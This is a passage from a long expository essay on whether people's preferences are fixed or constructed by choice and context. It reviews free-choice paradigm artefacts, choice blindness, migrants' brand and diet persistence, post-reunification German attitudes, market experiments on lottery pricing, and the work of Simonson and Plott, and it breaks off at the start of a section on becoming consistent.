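Suppose that a woman's true values for two items are 6 and 4. Her first ratings contain errors, and both happen to be 5. She then chooses the better item 80% of the time. If her later ratings are right on average, the expected ratings are

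chosen item: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6

rejected item: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4

The gap has grown from 0 to 1.2, but the true values are still 6 and 4. The second ratings differ because the experimenter has sorted the items by a choice that reflects those values. This is Heckman's problem on a small scale, since errors in the first ratings hid a difference that was already there.

Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski objected that this could explain the whole spread only if choices followed preferences unrealistically closely. In their 2008 reply, *Is choice a reliable predictor of choice*, Chen and Risen argued that the objection missed the main point. The example shows why it can affect only the size of the problem. If the woman picked the better item 60% of the time, the later ratings would average 5.2 and 4.8, still a gap of 0.4. The gap would disappear only if her choices were no better than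 chance.

Chen and Risen gave a general proof meant to show that the design always produces a positive spread when preferences are fixed. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) found that this proof was incorrect, although it could be recovered under narrower conditions.

That could fail when the first ratings are unequal. Suppose the true values are 6 and 5, but the woman first rates the items 7 and 4. She again chooses the better one 80% of the time. On average, she first rates the item she will choose 1.8 points higher than the other. Her second ratings are less extreme, so after the choice the average difference narrows to 0.6 instead of widening.

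Brehm's design is still flawed, because fixed preferences produce a positive spread on average when the first ratings are equal, as in the earlier example. Experimenters usually pick pairs with equal or close ratings to make the choice hard.

### Correcting the design

Researchers can measure the artefact with a control group. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain a version in which participants rate the items twice before choosing. The choice comes too late to affect the second ratings, so any spread between the items they later choose and reject must come from preferences they already had. In the example with true values of 6 and 4, this group would also show a spread of 1.2. If participants who made their choice after the first rating and before the second showed a spread of 1.7, the choice would have contributed 0.5.

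The comparison may underestimate the effect of choosing. Participants in the control group choose directly after the second rating. If they remember that rating and choose accordingly, the control group's spread will be too large.

Izuma and Murayama combined the early corrected studies in a meta-analysis and found that a smaller effect remained. They recommended that researchers stop using the uncorrected design. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined far more corrected studies (43, with 2,191 participants) and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. If the averages of two normally distributed groups differ by that much, a random member of the higher group would score higher than a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time. The effect is modest but large enough to decide some close choices.

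*Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* describes the spread as especially large for difficult choices, such as those between items of similar or uncertain value. This fits dissonance theory. But people's ratings are probably also noisier when they are uncertain, and noisier ratings make the artefact larger. A larger spread is therefore good evidence for dissonance only in designs that correct for the artefact.

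### When the chooser cannot see the options

Experimenters can avoid the artefact by setting up a choice that carries no information about the chooser's tastes. This is especially useful with infants, who cannot give ratings.

Suppose an infant has a fixed ranking of three toys, and all six possible rankings are equally likely. She takes toy A and leaves toy B. The experimenter then offers her B and a new toy, C. Only three rankings fit her first choice: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. She prefers C to B in two of these, so she should take C 67% of the time, even if rejecting B did not change her opinion of it.

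*Do Choices Affect Preferences* makes a related objection to experiments in which adults choose between items they have rated equally. When participants in the paper's own study had to compare the items explicitly, their choices did not change their preferences.

Silver and colleagues (2020), in *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, ran seven experiments with 189 infants who were too young to talk. Infants who had picked one of two toys tended to avoid the rejected toy when offered a choice between it and a new one. That result alone could be the 67% effect. But in one version the infants made their first choice without seeing the toys, so that choice could not have reflected a preference between them, and they still avoided the toy they had not picked. The effect disappeared when the researchers decided which toy an infant would play with, according to Neuroscience News' *Babies’ Random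 Choices Become Their Preferences*. This fits the idea that a choice changes people's preferences only if they feel they made it themselves, and it may help explain why hurricane shoppers went back to their old brands.

The evidence about age is mixed. In a later preregistered experiment, 200 children aged 16 to 36 months made a blind choice between two toys, and the effect of choosing on their preferences grew markedly with age. Children over 26 months preferred the toy they had chosen to a neutral one, and the neutral one to the toy they had discarded. If the effect depends on a sense of oneself as a chooser, which develops at around that age, infants should not show it.

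Infants' choices are also an unreliable measure in small studies. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a large multi-laboratory study, did not reproduce the well-known finding that infants prefer characters who help others. That preference is a different one, but many of the earlier studies measured it similarly, by watching which object an infant picked.

### When people are wrong about what they chose

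Petter Johansson and colleagues (2014) used a method called *choice blindness*. They showed adults pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, they secretly switched the photographs and presented the rejected face as the one the participant had chosen. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches.

Participants later chose between the same pairs again and rated each face separately. They now chose the originally rejected face more often and rated it more attractive than before. Here the artefact works against the effect. A participant who picks face A reveals, if anything, a preference for A, so if her preferences were fixed, she should pick A again. If she switches to B after being told that she chose it, her first choice cannot have revealed the preference for B.

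People probably miss the switch more often when they hardly care which face they get, and such people would often change their answer even without a switch. Researchers can avoid this selection effect by comparing all the switched pairs, whether or not participants noticed, with unswitched pairs. The higher ratings are also harder to explain by indifference alone.

*I Choose, Therefore I Like* similarly reports that people came to prefer faces they had chosen arbitrarily. But the effect may not extend to every kind of option. In a large preregistered online experiment, *Does choice change preferences* had participants make incentivised choices between monetary lotteries. The design randomised their initial choices without deceiving them, so those choices carried no information about their tastes. Participants did not later favour the lotteries they had chosen, and the study found no support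 for an effect of choice alone.

The lotteries had stated prizes and odds, whereas a face or an unfamiliar toy gives people little to calculate with. A past choice may matter more when someone has few other grounds for a preference. That could also explain why Fudenberg and colleagues found weak anchoring effects for ordinary goods but none for lotteries. The studies also differ in other ways, including their incentives, so this is a guess. An experiment using the same blind procedure and real stakes for both faces and lotteries could test it.

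### How long the change lasts

If choosing changes a preference for only ten minutes, it cannot explain years of loyalty unless the person keeps choosing. Short-term change seems common. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports that people who chose between the same pairs of snacks twice in one session were more likely to pick the same snack again if the two choices were close together. This shows that preferences changed during the session, but not that the first choice changed them. Heckman's randomly changing urn would also make repeated choices less likely to match as the time between them grew.

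Early experiments on timing gave conflicting results. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, describes two of them. In one, the spread between ratings of chosen and rejected books was as large half an hour after the choice as immediately afterwards. In the other, Elaine Walster's experiment with jobs, there was no spread at first. After four minutes, participants had moved towards the job they had rejected, apparently out of regret. After fifteen minutes, they favoured the job they had chosen, and by ninety minutes their ratings had returned to their starting point. Simon and colleagues likewise found that most of the shifts in their job-choice experiment had faded within a week.

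Tali Sharot and colleagues (2012) reported an effect that lasted much longer. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, participants rated holiday destinations, chose between similar ones, and rated them again immediately and about three years later. Both times, they gave higher ratings to the destinations they had chosen, but only when they had made the choice themselves rather than followed a computer's instructions.

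Neither the three-year delay nor the comparison with the computer would rule out the artefact. If someone has always valued Greece at 6 and Thailand at 4, they will choose Greece, and the difference will still be there three years later. A computer's random instruction will be unrelated to that difference. An unchanged preference would therefore produce a lasting spread after free choices and none after instructed ones. Sharot and colleagues maintain that existing preferences could not account for their results, but the delay does not strengthen that argument. It can show how long the effect lasts only if other evidence has established that the effect exists.

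A long follow-up after an uninformative choice would be more persuasive. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* comes closer to this. It successfully repeated the trick with switched faces in Singapore and had participants rate the faces two weeks later. The ratings did not differ between switched and unswitched trials, which suggests that any change had worn off by then. But choosing a photograph once is a weak test of lasting loyalty to a product, because shoppers usually use what they buy and then buy it again, and each purchase could renew a change that would otherwise fade in days.

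## What happens to preferences when people move to a new setting?

Migration is close to an experiment in which people spend twenty years shopping somewhere else, whereas laboratory studies can follow the effect of a choice for only a few weeks. Someone who moves across the country meets new shops, prices, advertisements and neighbours, while her past stays the same. Her new neighbours share her present setting but not her history, so if she keeps choosing differently from them, the setting alone cannot explain why.

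If she comes to resemble them immediately, that would suggest she constructs her preference anew each time, like Omar. If she comes to resemble them slowly, that would suggest her preference depends on past contexts, like Lena's. If she never does, that would suggest her preference is either fixed, like Ruth's, or changing very slowly.

Suppose brand A has 70% of sales in the state people leave and 30% in the state they enter, and recent arrivals buy it 46% of the time. The two states differ by 40 percentage points, and the arrivals differ from the locals by 16, so 60% of the gap has closed.

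### Brands from another state

Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, found about that split among Americans who had moved between states. They combined the purchase records of about 38,000 households with a survey of where the members had lived, and looked at the two leading brands in each of 238 categories of packaged goods. The market shares of such brands vary widely across the country, so migrants often arrive in a place where a different brand is the favourite.

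About 60% of the gap closed immediately after a move. Half of the rest took more than 20 years to close, and a difference was still detectable after 50 years. In the invented example, purchases of brand A would drop from 70% to 46% on arrival. If half of the remaining gap closed every 20 years, they would reach 38% after 20 years and 33% after 50. Lena would need a yearly carry-over of about 0.97 to change at that rate.

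Age at moving mattered too. People who had moved as children ended up buying much like the locals, while those who had moved as adults still differed more from them. Lena's equation cannot produce this pattern, because her carry-over is the same at every age, but a running average over a lifetime can. Someone who moved at 10 and is now 30 has spent a third of her life in the old state, while someone who moved at 40 and is now 60 has spent two thirds of her life there, although both moved 20 years ago. Early movers have less old experience to outweigh, so childhood need not be a specially receptive period.

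Past context is the natural explanation for the part of the gap between migrants' and locals' purchases that persists after a move. Migrants and locals buy from the same shelves and still choose differently, so this part of the gap does not come from preferences constructed anew at each purchase. A fixed preference does not explain it either, because it shrinks with time in the new state and depends on how long the person lived in the old one.

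The 60% of the gap that closes at once is harder to interpret. A migrant may find that her old brand costs more in the new state or that shops there don't stock it. She would then switch even if she liked both brands exactly as much as before. Bronnenberg and colleagues hold these present conditions constant by comparing people in the same state. This isolates the effect of the past, but it doesn't separate constructed preferences from ordinary responses to price and supply in the immediate change. The 60% is therefore at most an upper limit on how much of the gap repeated construction explains.

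These percentages also measure only differences between places. They would not reflect a taste that is equally common in every state, such as a liking for sweet drinks, or lasting differences between people who grew up in the same town. So they don't show that 40% of all brand preference comes from the past.

### Rice, wheat and the cost of keeping a taste

A preference seems stronger when people give something up to satisfy it. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, measured what Indian migrants gave up to eat the food of their home states. He used surveys from 1983 and 1987–88 that recorded 240,040 households' consumption of 169 foods. Interviewers visited about ten households in each village or urban block, so he could compare migrants with neighbours who faced nearly the same prices.

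Tastes in India varied widely by region. Rice and wheat had similar relative prices in Kerala and Punjab, yet Keralites ate 13 times as much rice as wheat and Punjabis ate 10 times as much wheat as rice. Migrants kept some of this difference when they moved. If two migrants lived in the same village, and one came from a state where rice's share of spending on rice and wheat was 10 percentage points higher, rice's share would be about 1.9 points higher in her household than in the other's. Most of the difference between the states had therefore disappeared among migrants, though the village's prices must explain some of that change.

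Migrant households obtained 1.6% fewer calories than their neighbours for the same food spending. The shortfall reached 7.2% when both husband and wife had migrated to a village where their home state's typical diet was an expensive source of calories. Undernourished households in that position still obtained over 5% fewer calories, so the shortfall was not limited to families with calories to spare. The quarter of migrants whose home diets best suited the local prices obtained 2.1% more calories than their neighbours, which a general disadvantage of being a newcomer would not explain.

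Migrants might also show this pattern because they don't know the local foods or how to cook them. If so, the shortfall should have been larger when the wife was the newcomer, since women usually bought and prepared the food. But among households whose home diet was expensive, it was 1.9% when only the wife had migrated and 3.3% when only the husband had. Atkin attributes this difference to husbands having more say over what the household ate.

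Migrants also adjusted to prices. Where home foods were expensive, the extra resemblance between their diet and their home state's fell by about half. They seem to have known about alternatives and still accepted part of the cost. What people buy can therefore change much more than their tastes do.

Migrants' taste for their home diet, or at least its effect on their calorie intake, faded over time. The average calorie shortfall disappeared when the analysis excluded migrants who had arrived within the past 20 years. Among the remaining migrants, those with expensive home diets still obtained about 1.7% fewer calories, compared with 3.2% when recent arrivals were included.

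### Who moves, and what they take along

People choose whether and where to move, which can make preferences appear to change when they have not. Someone who already prefers the coffee that people drink in the West may be more willing to move there. Her purchases would match the locals' from the first day, and a researcher who assumed that she used to buy what her old neighbours bought would wrongly conclude that her preferences changed as soon as she moved.

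Selection can also look like slow convergence. Suppose 100 people move. Fifty always buy their old brand, and fifty adopt the local one in their first week. Over the next 20 years, 30 of the loyal buyers move back, but only 10 of the others do. Buyers of the old brand fall from 50% of the migrants to 33% of those who remain, although nobody has switched since the first week. The American study mostly compared different people who had moved at different times, so such return migration could make its estimate of convergence too high. Following the same households before and after they move would solve both problems.

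Atkin used a marriage custom to reduce the first problem. In much of India, wives move to their husband's village, usually within the same state. He compared households in which the wife had moved from another state at marriage with those in which she had moved from another village in the same state. These two groups looked much more alike than migrants and non-migrants in general, and the women had not moved for work. The households with a wife from another state still obtained 1.2% fewer calories than the others. Families that arrange distant marriages may be unusual in other ways, but it is less obvious why this would make the couple's diet resemble that of the wife's home state.

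People can also take part of their old context with them. The extra resemblance between a migrant household's diet and the home state's was about five times as large when both spouses were migrants as when only one was. Part of the reason may be that two people with the same taste have more influence on dinner than one, but each spouse is also part of the other's surroundings. A husband may cook rice because his wife expects it, while she eats it because he cooks it, and neither would bother if they lived alone. In that case, the couple would keep constructing the preference in a small piece of the old setting, and it would look like a disposition that had survived the move.

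### When the regime changed and the people stayed

German reunification changed the setting around people who mostly stayed where they were. East Germans had lived since the war under a Communist state with extensive redistribution because of where the occupying powers had drawn their boundaries, regardless of what East Germans wanted. In the working paper *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005; published as an article in 2007) asked whether this history had changed people's views of what the state should do.

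After reunification, East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did. Poorer people have more to gain from redistribution, but the difference remained after controls for economic incentives. Forty-five years of dictatorship might well have turned people against state control instead. Econlib (2005), an economics blog, quotes a passage in which the two economists allow for either reaction.

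The difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under Communism for longer. It was also shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would disappear in one to two generations. A difference that grows with exposure and fades afterwards is hard to attribute to fixed preferences. The comparison is imperfect, though, because millions of people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked the regime were presumably more likely to go.

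*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) reports that East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed significantly. The slowdown makes any projection from the early years doubtful. For example, if half of the gap fades by 20% a year and the other half by 2%, 34% of the gap remains after 20 years, nearly all of it from the slow half. But the whole gap shrinks by 11% in the first year, and a projection at that rate would leave only about 10% after 20 years.

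The follow-up also found signs that parents had passed these preferences on to children born after reunification. Someone born in Leipzig in 1995 never lived under Communism. Her parents may like a strong state because they did, and their preference was part of the setting in which she grew up. Regional differences in wages, employers and politics also continued after 1990. The remaining gap between East and West may therefore be due to present contexts as well as past ones.

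It is also unclear whether Communism changed what people wanted or what they thought would work. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the working paper, lists indoctrination and getting used to an intrusive public sector as possible causes. Two people may care equally about secure pensions and still disagree about who should provide them, because one has seen only state pensions and distrusts private ones. Their beliefs differ, and new information could lead them to agree without changing what either values.

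### Investors who remember bad years

The same ambiguity arises with preferences about financial risk. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to study people who had lived through poor stock market returns. These people said they were less willing to take financial risks and were less likely to own stocks. Those who did own stocks put a smaller share of their savings into them.

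Comparing investors of different ages in the same year works like comparing migrants with locals, because they face the same market but bring different histories to it. Age itself could affect caution, but how the young compare with the old changes over time. Young Americans in the early 1980s had known mainly the poor returns of the 1970s, while those in the late 1990s had known mainly a boom.

Malmendier and Nagel summarised each person's history as a weighted average of the yearly returns since birth. The weight on the return k years ago is proportional to

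(age − k)^λ

where the data determine λ. If λ is 1, the weights fall in a straight line to zero at birth. Last year's return then makes up 6.7% of a 30-year-old's average but only 3.3% of a 60-year-old's, so a crash has about twice the effect on the younger person. Their estimates did give recent years more weight, though returns from decades earlier still mattered.

A smaller holding of stocks can reflect pessimism or a greater dislike of risk. In a standard model of investment, the share of wealth that someone puts into stocks is

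share = m / (γσ²)

Here m is the extra return she expects from stocks, σ² is the variance of that return, and γ is her aversion to risk. With m at 6%, σ² at 0.04 and γ at 3, she invests half her wealth in stocks. If a crash either halves m or doubles γ, she invests a quarter. A researcher who sees only her portfolio cannot tell which of the two changed, however many years the data cover.

People who had experienced low returns were more pessimistic about future ones, which suggests that their beliefs had changed. People who had experienced low returns on bonds were also less likely to own bonds. This effect is specific to the asset, so it looks more like a lesson about that market than a general change in attitude to risk. Answers to the survey's question about willingness to take financial risks point towards a change in preferences, but someone who thinks that markets seldom reward risk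 may also answer cautiously. Lotteries with stated odds would be a better test of preferences, because they leave less room for different beliefs about the chances. Both beliefs and preferences may have changed, but the evidence for changed beliefs is clearer.

### Habits that depend on the setting

Moving had a much quicker effect on students who changed universities. In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (2005), Wendy Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt asked transfer students about exercising, reading a newspaper and watching television before and after the move. Strong habits survived mainly when the setting for the activity stayed similar. When the setting changed, what students did depended more, in some cases, on their current intentions.

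These students look like Omar, but a habit also depends on past behavior. A student who has run around the same lake every morning for two years may put on her shoes without thinking when she sees it, because the lake triggers a habit she formed over those years. A visitor seeing the lake for the first time feels no such urge. So even when behavior changes immediately after a move, the past could still have played a part. To test whether it did, researchers would also have to observe newcomers to the old setting. If the lake alone produced the running, newcomers should run as much as long-term residents do.

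The result can be consistent with the decades-long persistence of brand purchases, because a supermarket in a new state has much in common with the old one. Migrants find their usual coffee in the same tin, and seeing the tin may be enough to prompt them to buy it. Some of their apparent loyalty could therefore be a habit prompted by a cue that is also present in the new state. The habit would still have formed in the past, but it might end quickly if the manufacturer changed the packaging.

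### Changed preferences or changed circumstances

Moving in with a partner also changes a person's setting. Economists often assume that it does not change people's preferences, because this lets them use single people's purchases to work out what each partner in a couple wants. Comparing singles with couples is a poor check on this assumption, since a couple's shopping mixes two people's wishes and people do not pair up at random. For example, if 80 out of 100 savers and 20 out of 100 spenders find partners, savers make up 80% of partnered people and 20% of singles, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

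Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, uses a thought experiment to deal with couples' mixed shopping. Hubner takes a couple's purchases at different prices and replaces the partners' preferences with those revealed by a single man's and a single woman's purchases. The test is whether two people with those preferences, sharing a household, could have made the couple's choices. If preferences are stable, such replacements must be able to explain the choices of couples and singles together, which requires enough singles with each kind of preference.

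This test rejected stable preferences in data from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain. But Hubner does not observe people marrying or separating, so the conclusion depends on assumptions about how people pair up. In the invented population, too few savers remain single to represent those with partners, so a test of this kind might reject stability even if people had only sorted into couples by preference and their preferences had not changed.

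An earthquake can change both people's preferences and their finances. Someone who says afterwards that she would rather have money now than later may have become more impatient, or she may just need the money. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong, 2026) uses spending to distinguish these explanations. In a simple two-period case, a person with total resources Y spends Y/(1 + β) now, where β is the weight she gives to her future well-being. With €40,000 and a β of 0.9, she spends €21,053. If β falls to 0.8, she spends €22,222. If β stays at 0.9 but her resources fall to €36,000, she spends €18,947. Either change could make her sound more impatient in a survey, but she spends more only if β falls.

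Molnar and colleagues studied how the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, in central Italy, affected patience and spending. The Bank of Italy's household survey had measured patience in two rounds before the earthquake and did so again in two rounds after it. Seismic waves spread unevenly through the area's varied geology, so some households felt the earthquake while others at similar distances did not. The researchers compared these two groups, excluding households whose homes were damaged. Households that felt the earthquake gave more impatient answers, and those with enough savings to increase their spending spent about €175 (11%) more a month on everyday goods and services. Incomes in the two groups moved in parallel, which is evidence against a change in resources as the explanation.

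Their method rules out a shortage of money more convincingly than it rules out changed beliefs. Someone who expects to die sooner has more reason to spend now, even if their preferences haven't changed. They calculate that this could explain the survey answers only if a 40-year-old came to expect half as many remaining years of life, which is implausible. But they concede that beliefs and preferences are hard to separate, because both affect every choice between now and later.

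The extra spending lasted for at least three years and was no longer statistically significant after seven. By then the affected households had used up much of their savings, so they may have become more patient or just had less left to spend. Molnar and colleagues think that psychological stress caused the impatience, and the effect was strongest among the old and the less healthy. The earthquake may have left a lasting disposition, or people may have kept forming the same impatient preference because they still lived among reminders of it. Studying households that later left the area could help to settle this, because they experienced the earthquake but no longer lived among most of the reminders.

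## Does experience uncover a preference or shape one?

A migrant who tries the local coffee in her new state and likes it at once may not have changed. Perhaps she would always have liked it but had never had the chance to try it. Her purchases would change after the move, but Simonson would say that the new setting revealed a *dormant* preference, one she already had before she tasted the coffee.

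### Letting people try it

Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, expected inherent preferences to show most clearly in experience, because using a thing differs from choosing it. A shopper choosing a pillow can compare it with the other pillows, their labels and their prices. In bed she has little to compare it with, and how well she sleeps depends mostly on the pillow and her neck.

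This suggests a test in which people use something unfamiliar long enough to get to know it. On Simonson's view, those who come to like it were disposed to like it all along.

No result could count against this view. Suppose 100 people who have never eaten liquorice eat some every day for a month, and 30 end up liking it. Simonson could say that those 30 had a dormant liking, while a constructionist could say that eating liquorice for a month created the liking. Both could say the same if the number were 5 or 80. The argument for a dormant liking is circular, because the only evidence for it is the later liking that it is supposed to explain.

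Simonson discussed falsifiability in his 2008 reply to his commentators. But as with the pillow, someone who still dislikes liquorice after a month could have a liking for it that context masked or that faded while dormant, so the test is even harder to fail.

Explaining something by a disposition is not always circular. Chemists can say that sugar was soluble before anyone put it in water because they can predict from its structure that it will dissolve. The general dispositions that Kivetz and colleagues describe, such as a liking for comfort or speed, could likewise be used to predict preferences. A researcher could measure how much people like aniseed and other strong flavours, and predict who will like liquorice before anyone tries it. If the predictions were accurate, the month of eating liquorice could not be the whole explanation for their liking it. Twin studies provide evidence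 of this kind, since one twin's tastes help to predict the other's. But the month could still have made everyone like liquorice more, even if the researcher accurately predicted who would like it most.

A researcher would have to vary the circumstances of the month to measure what they contributed. Suppose 50 of the newcomers, picked at random, eat their liquorice at parties and the other 50 eat it alone at their desks. The two groups should contain about the same number of people with a dormant liking. If 25 people in the first group come to like liquorice and only 10 in the second do, the circumstances must have affected some of them. Economists have used this kind of comparison to study the effects of experience in markets.

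### Learning what one wants by trading

Charles Plott, who with David Grether had tried to make preference reversals disappear, proposed an economist's version of the idea in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have underlying preferences that they must discover through practice, much as they discover facts about their surroundings, so their choices may be erratic at first and more orderly later. The hypothesis suits economists, who, as Plott points out, mostly want to explain what people do in markets and committees and seldom ask how they think. If confusion disappears with practice, standard theory can still describe experienced traders.

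John List's 2003 study of traders is well-known evidence for this view. People often demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. List gave people at a sports-card show one of two items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Inexperienced people mostly kept what they had, while experienced traders swapped about as often as standard theory predicts. List also tested whether this difference arose because people who part with things easily are more likely to become traders, and concluded that experience itself played a significant part.

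Experience could have reduced the endowment effect in two ways. A dealer may have discovered that she had never cared much which of the two items she owned. Or years of dealing may have taught her to see the items she owns as stock instead of personal possessions.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden studied the same gap between buying and selling values in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003). As an alternative to discovery, they proposed the *shaping* hypothesis, under which people adjust their preferences in response to the prices they see. In their repeated markets, bids moved towards prices from earlier rounds.

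Experience can narrow the gap between bids and asking prices by shaping preferences, without anyone learning what she wants. Many of these experiments used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid. In the selling version, the seller with the lowest asking price sells at the second-lowest. Suppose five buyers bid £2, £3, £4, £5 and £6, and five sellers ask for £6, £7, £8, £9 and £10. The buyers see a price of £5, above their average bid of £4, and the sellers see a price of £7, below their average asking price of £8. If everyone then moves a quarter of the way towards the price they saw, the average bid rises to £4.25 and the average asking price falls to £7.75. The gap shrinks from £4 to £3.50, and it looks as if an anomaly is fading with experience.

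Knetsch, Tang and Thaler replaced the auction's second-price rule with a ninth-price rule. This should make no difference to people who know what a thing is worth to them. But in a small group of buyers, the ninth-highest bid is near the bottom of the range, so if prices shape preferences, the bids should fall and the gap should widen. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, cite this experiment among the evidence that prices affect what people say a thing is worth to them.

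In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) studied preference reversals in repeated auctions and considered the same tendency to move bids towards past prices. As the title indicates, experience removed some anomalies but created others. If experience only removed mistakes and revealed orderly preferences, we would have no reason to expect new anomalies.

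### Prices that carry no information

In an ordinary market, a person who discovers her preference can behave exactly like a person whose preference the market shapes. Suppose a woman owns a lottery ticket that is worth £5 to her, but she asks £8 for it. The market price turns out to be £6, so she keeps the ticket and misses a gain of £1. Next time she lowers her asking price, which brings it closer to both her true value of £5 and the market price of £6. Someone with no settled value who followed the market would have done the same. Isoni and colleagues call the pressure from such costly mistakes *market discipline*.

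Now suppose the ticket is worth only £3 to her, but she asks £4 and the market price is £7.60. She sells at £7.60, as she would have if she had asked £3. Her mistake costs her nothing, so market discipline gives her no reason to change her asking price. If she asks £5 next time, the price has influenced her in some other way.

Isoni and colleagues built an experiment around this difference. They gave 204 students lotteries that the students could sell back to the experimenters. In each round, the students went through a list of prices and said whether they would sell at each. The highest price a student refused became her asking price. The median asking price in her group became the market price, and everyone who had asked for less sold at it. At the end, the computer picked one round to count for real money. The students knew the odds, and nobody could trade the lotteries outside the laboratory,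 so they could learn nothing useful from the market price about what a lottery was worth to them.

In the first part, each student owned a lottery with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50, which pays £3.45 on average. Before trading, they predicted its price in another group by picking from a list of ranges. The middle range was £10 to £14.90 for a randomly chosen half of the students and £3.10 to £4 for the rest. Their median predictions were £12.25 and £4.05, respectively, and the median asking prices they then set were £10.05 and £5.40. Nobody had yet seen a market price or made a costly mistake, so market discipline cannot explain the difference.

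Eight rounds of trading closed about 40% of the gap. The average market price fell from £10.19 to £6.33 in the groups that had seen the high ranges, and from £6.90 to £4.38 in the others. If both groups had been discovering what the lottery was worth to them, they should have ended up at about the same price, because chance had decided who saw which ranges. More rounds might have closed the gap further. Isoni and colleagues fitted a curve to the prices and projected that they would settle at £6.35 and £4.75, but the evidence that these figures differ is weak.

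In the second part, Isoni and colleagues largely removed market discipline by putting owners of a poor lottery (an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9) in the same market as owners of a good one (a 20% chance of £7 and an 80% chance of £14). Each of these markets also had one owner of a lottery that paid £7 or £9. Nobody could ask for less than her lottery's lower prize or more than its higher prize, so the median ask always lay between £7 and £9. Owners of the poor lottery nearly always sold at a very good price, and owners of the good one nearly always kept it. In comparison markets, everyone owned the same lottery.

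| Average asking price | Round 1 | Round 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor lottery, mixed market | £4.64 | £5.67 |
| Poor lottery, comparison market | £4.25 | £3.83 |
| Good lottery, mixed market | £10.91 | £10.09 |
| Good lottery, comparison market | £11.17 | £10.97 |

In the mixed markets, owners of both lotteries moved towards the market price, although few of them had lost anything by their earlier answers.

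The researchers then regrouped these students so that everyone in a market owned the same lottery. Before the students saw a price in their new group, their average asking price for the poor lottery dropped from £5.67 to £5.35, which suggests that they had some view of its worth that did not come from the earlier prices. After eight more rounds, the poor lottery's price was still £4.42, against £3.68 in the comparison markets, and the good lottery's price was £10.33, against £10.93. The evidence for these two differences is weaker than for the first effect of the price lists, because they are statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes that any difference must go in the predicted direction.

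The students' asking prices also became more alike within each market as the rounds went on, while the differences between markets grew. Someone who saw only one market would have missed those differences and might have concluded that the students were finding out what the lottery was worth.

Isoni and colleagues conclude that people have underlying preferences of some kind, but that irrelevant prices can affect them and the effect may last. That seems fair, although it is less certain that the students' preferences for the lotteries changed. Someone who has sold at £7.60 several times may refuse £5 because it now feels like a bad deal, even if she likes the lottery no less than before. Isoni and colleagues suggest this as one reason high prices had a stronger effect than low ones. Another is that people may have hoped asking for more would keep prices high. In either case, the market would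 have changed the price they would accept without changing how much they valued the lottery itself.

### When context changes the experience

Simonson could also object that these students were only making decisions, since they did not learn what their lotteries paid until after the last round. He expects decisions to be open to outside influences. His claim is about what happens when people experience something by tasting it, hearing it or sleeping on it.

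In *Preference construction and preference stability*, Bettman, Luce and Payne replied that context affects these experiences too. A beer experiment by Leonard Lee, Shane Frederick and Dan Ariely (2006) supports them. Pub customers tasted ordinary beer and the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group gave their opinion without knowing about the vinegar, a second learned about it before tasting, and a third learned about it after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred.

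Learning that the beer contained vinegar made people like it significantly less only if they learned it before they drank. If they had marked the beer down simply because they disapproved of vinegar in it, the timing should not have mattered. The expectation probably changed how the beer tasted. By Simonson's test, fewer of the people told before drinking would therefore have a dormant liking for vinegar in beer, although all the groups tried the same beer and should have started with much the same dispositions.

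The result also gives Simonson some support. People who tasted first formed an opinion and largely kept it after hearing the unwelcome news, which is what he would expect if sensation can outweigh other influences. He could say that tasting without information reveals the inherent preference and that the warning masks it. But people who taste without a warning also have expectations, because they think they are drinking normal beer, and the experiment gives no reason to treat either group's belief as neutral. The experiment was also too short to show whether people who had heard the warning would come to like the beer after drinking it for a month.

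Simonson's test also assumes that people can tell whether they like an experience. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec questioned this in a paper named after Tom Sawyer, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who persuades his friends to pay to paint a fence. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. The first group offered more money for a longer reading, while the second demanded more money to listen to one, so the question influenced whether students treated the reading as a treat or a chore.

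This is a more basic effect than a shift in a price. In the headphone example, the context influenced only how the shopper traded battery life against price, whereas for the poetry reading it helped determine whether more was better or worse. Poetry read by a professor may be unusual, since few people would need a cue to decide whether a longer headache is worse. Simonson can also reply that the students were mostly judging the reading in advance.

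### Becoming consistent

People often become more consistent as they get to know a type of product. Hoeffler and Ariely wanted to know which part of the experience is responsible. In their first study, which resembles Simonson's test, they paid 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises that varied in loudness and length. Each noise earned points, and the students understood that most of their pay depended on the total.

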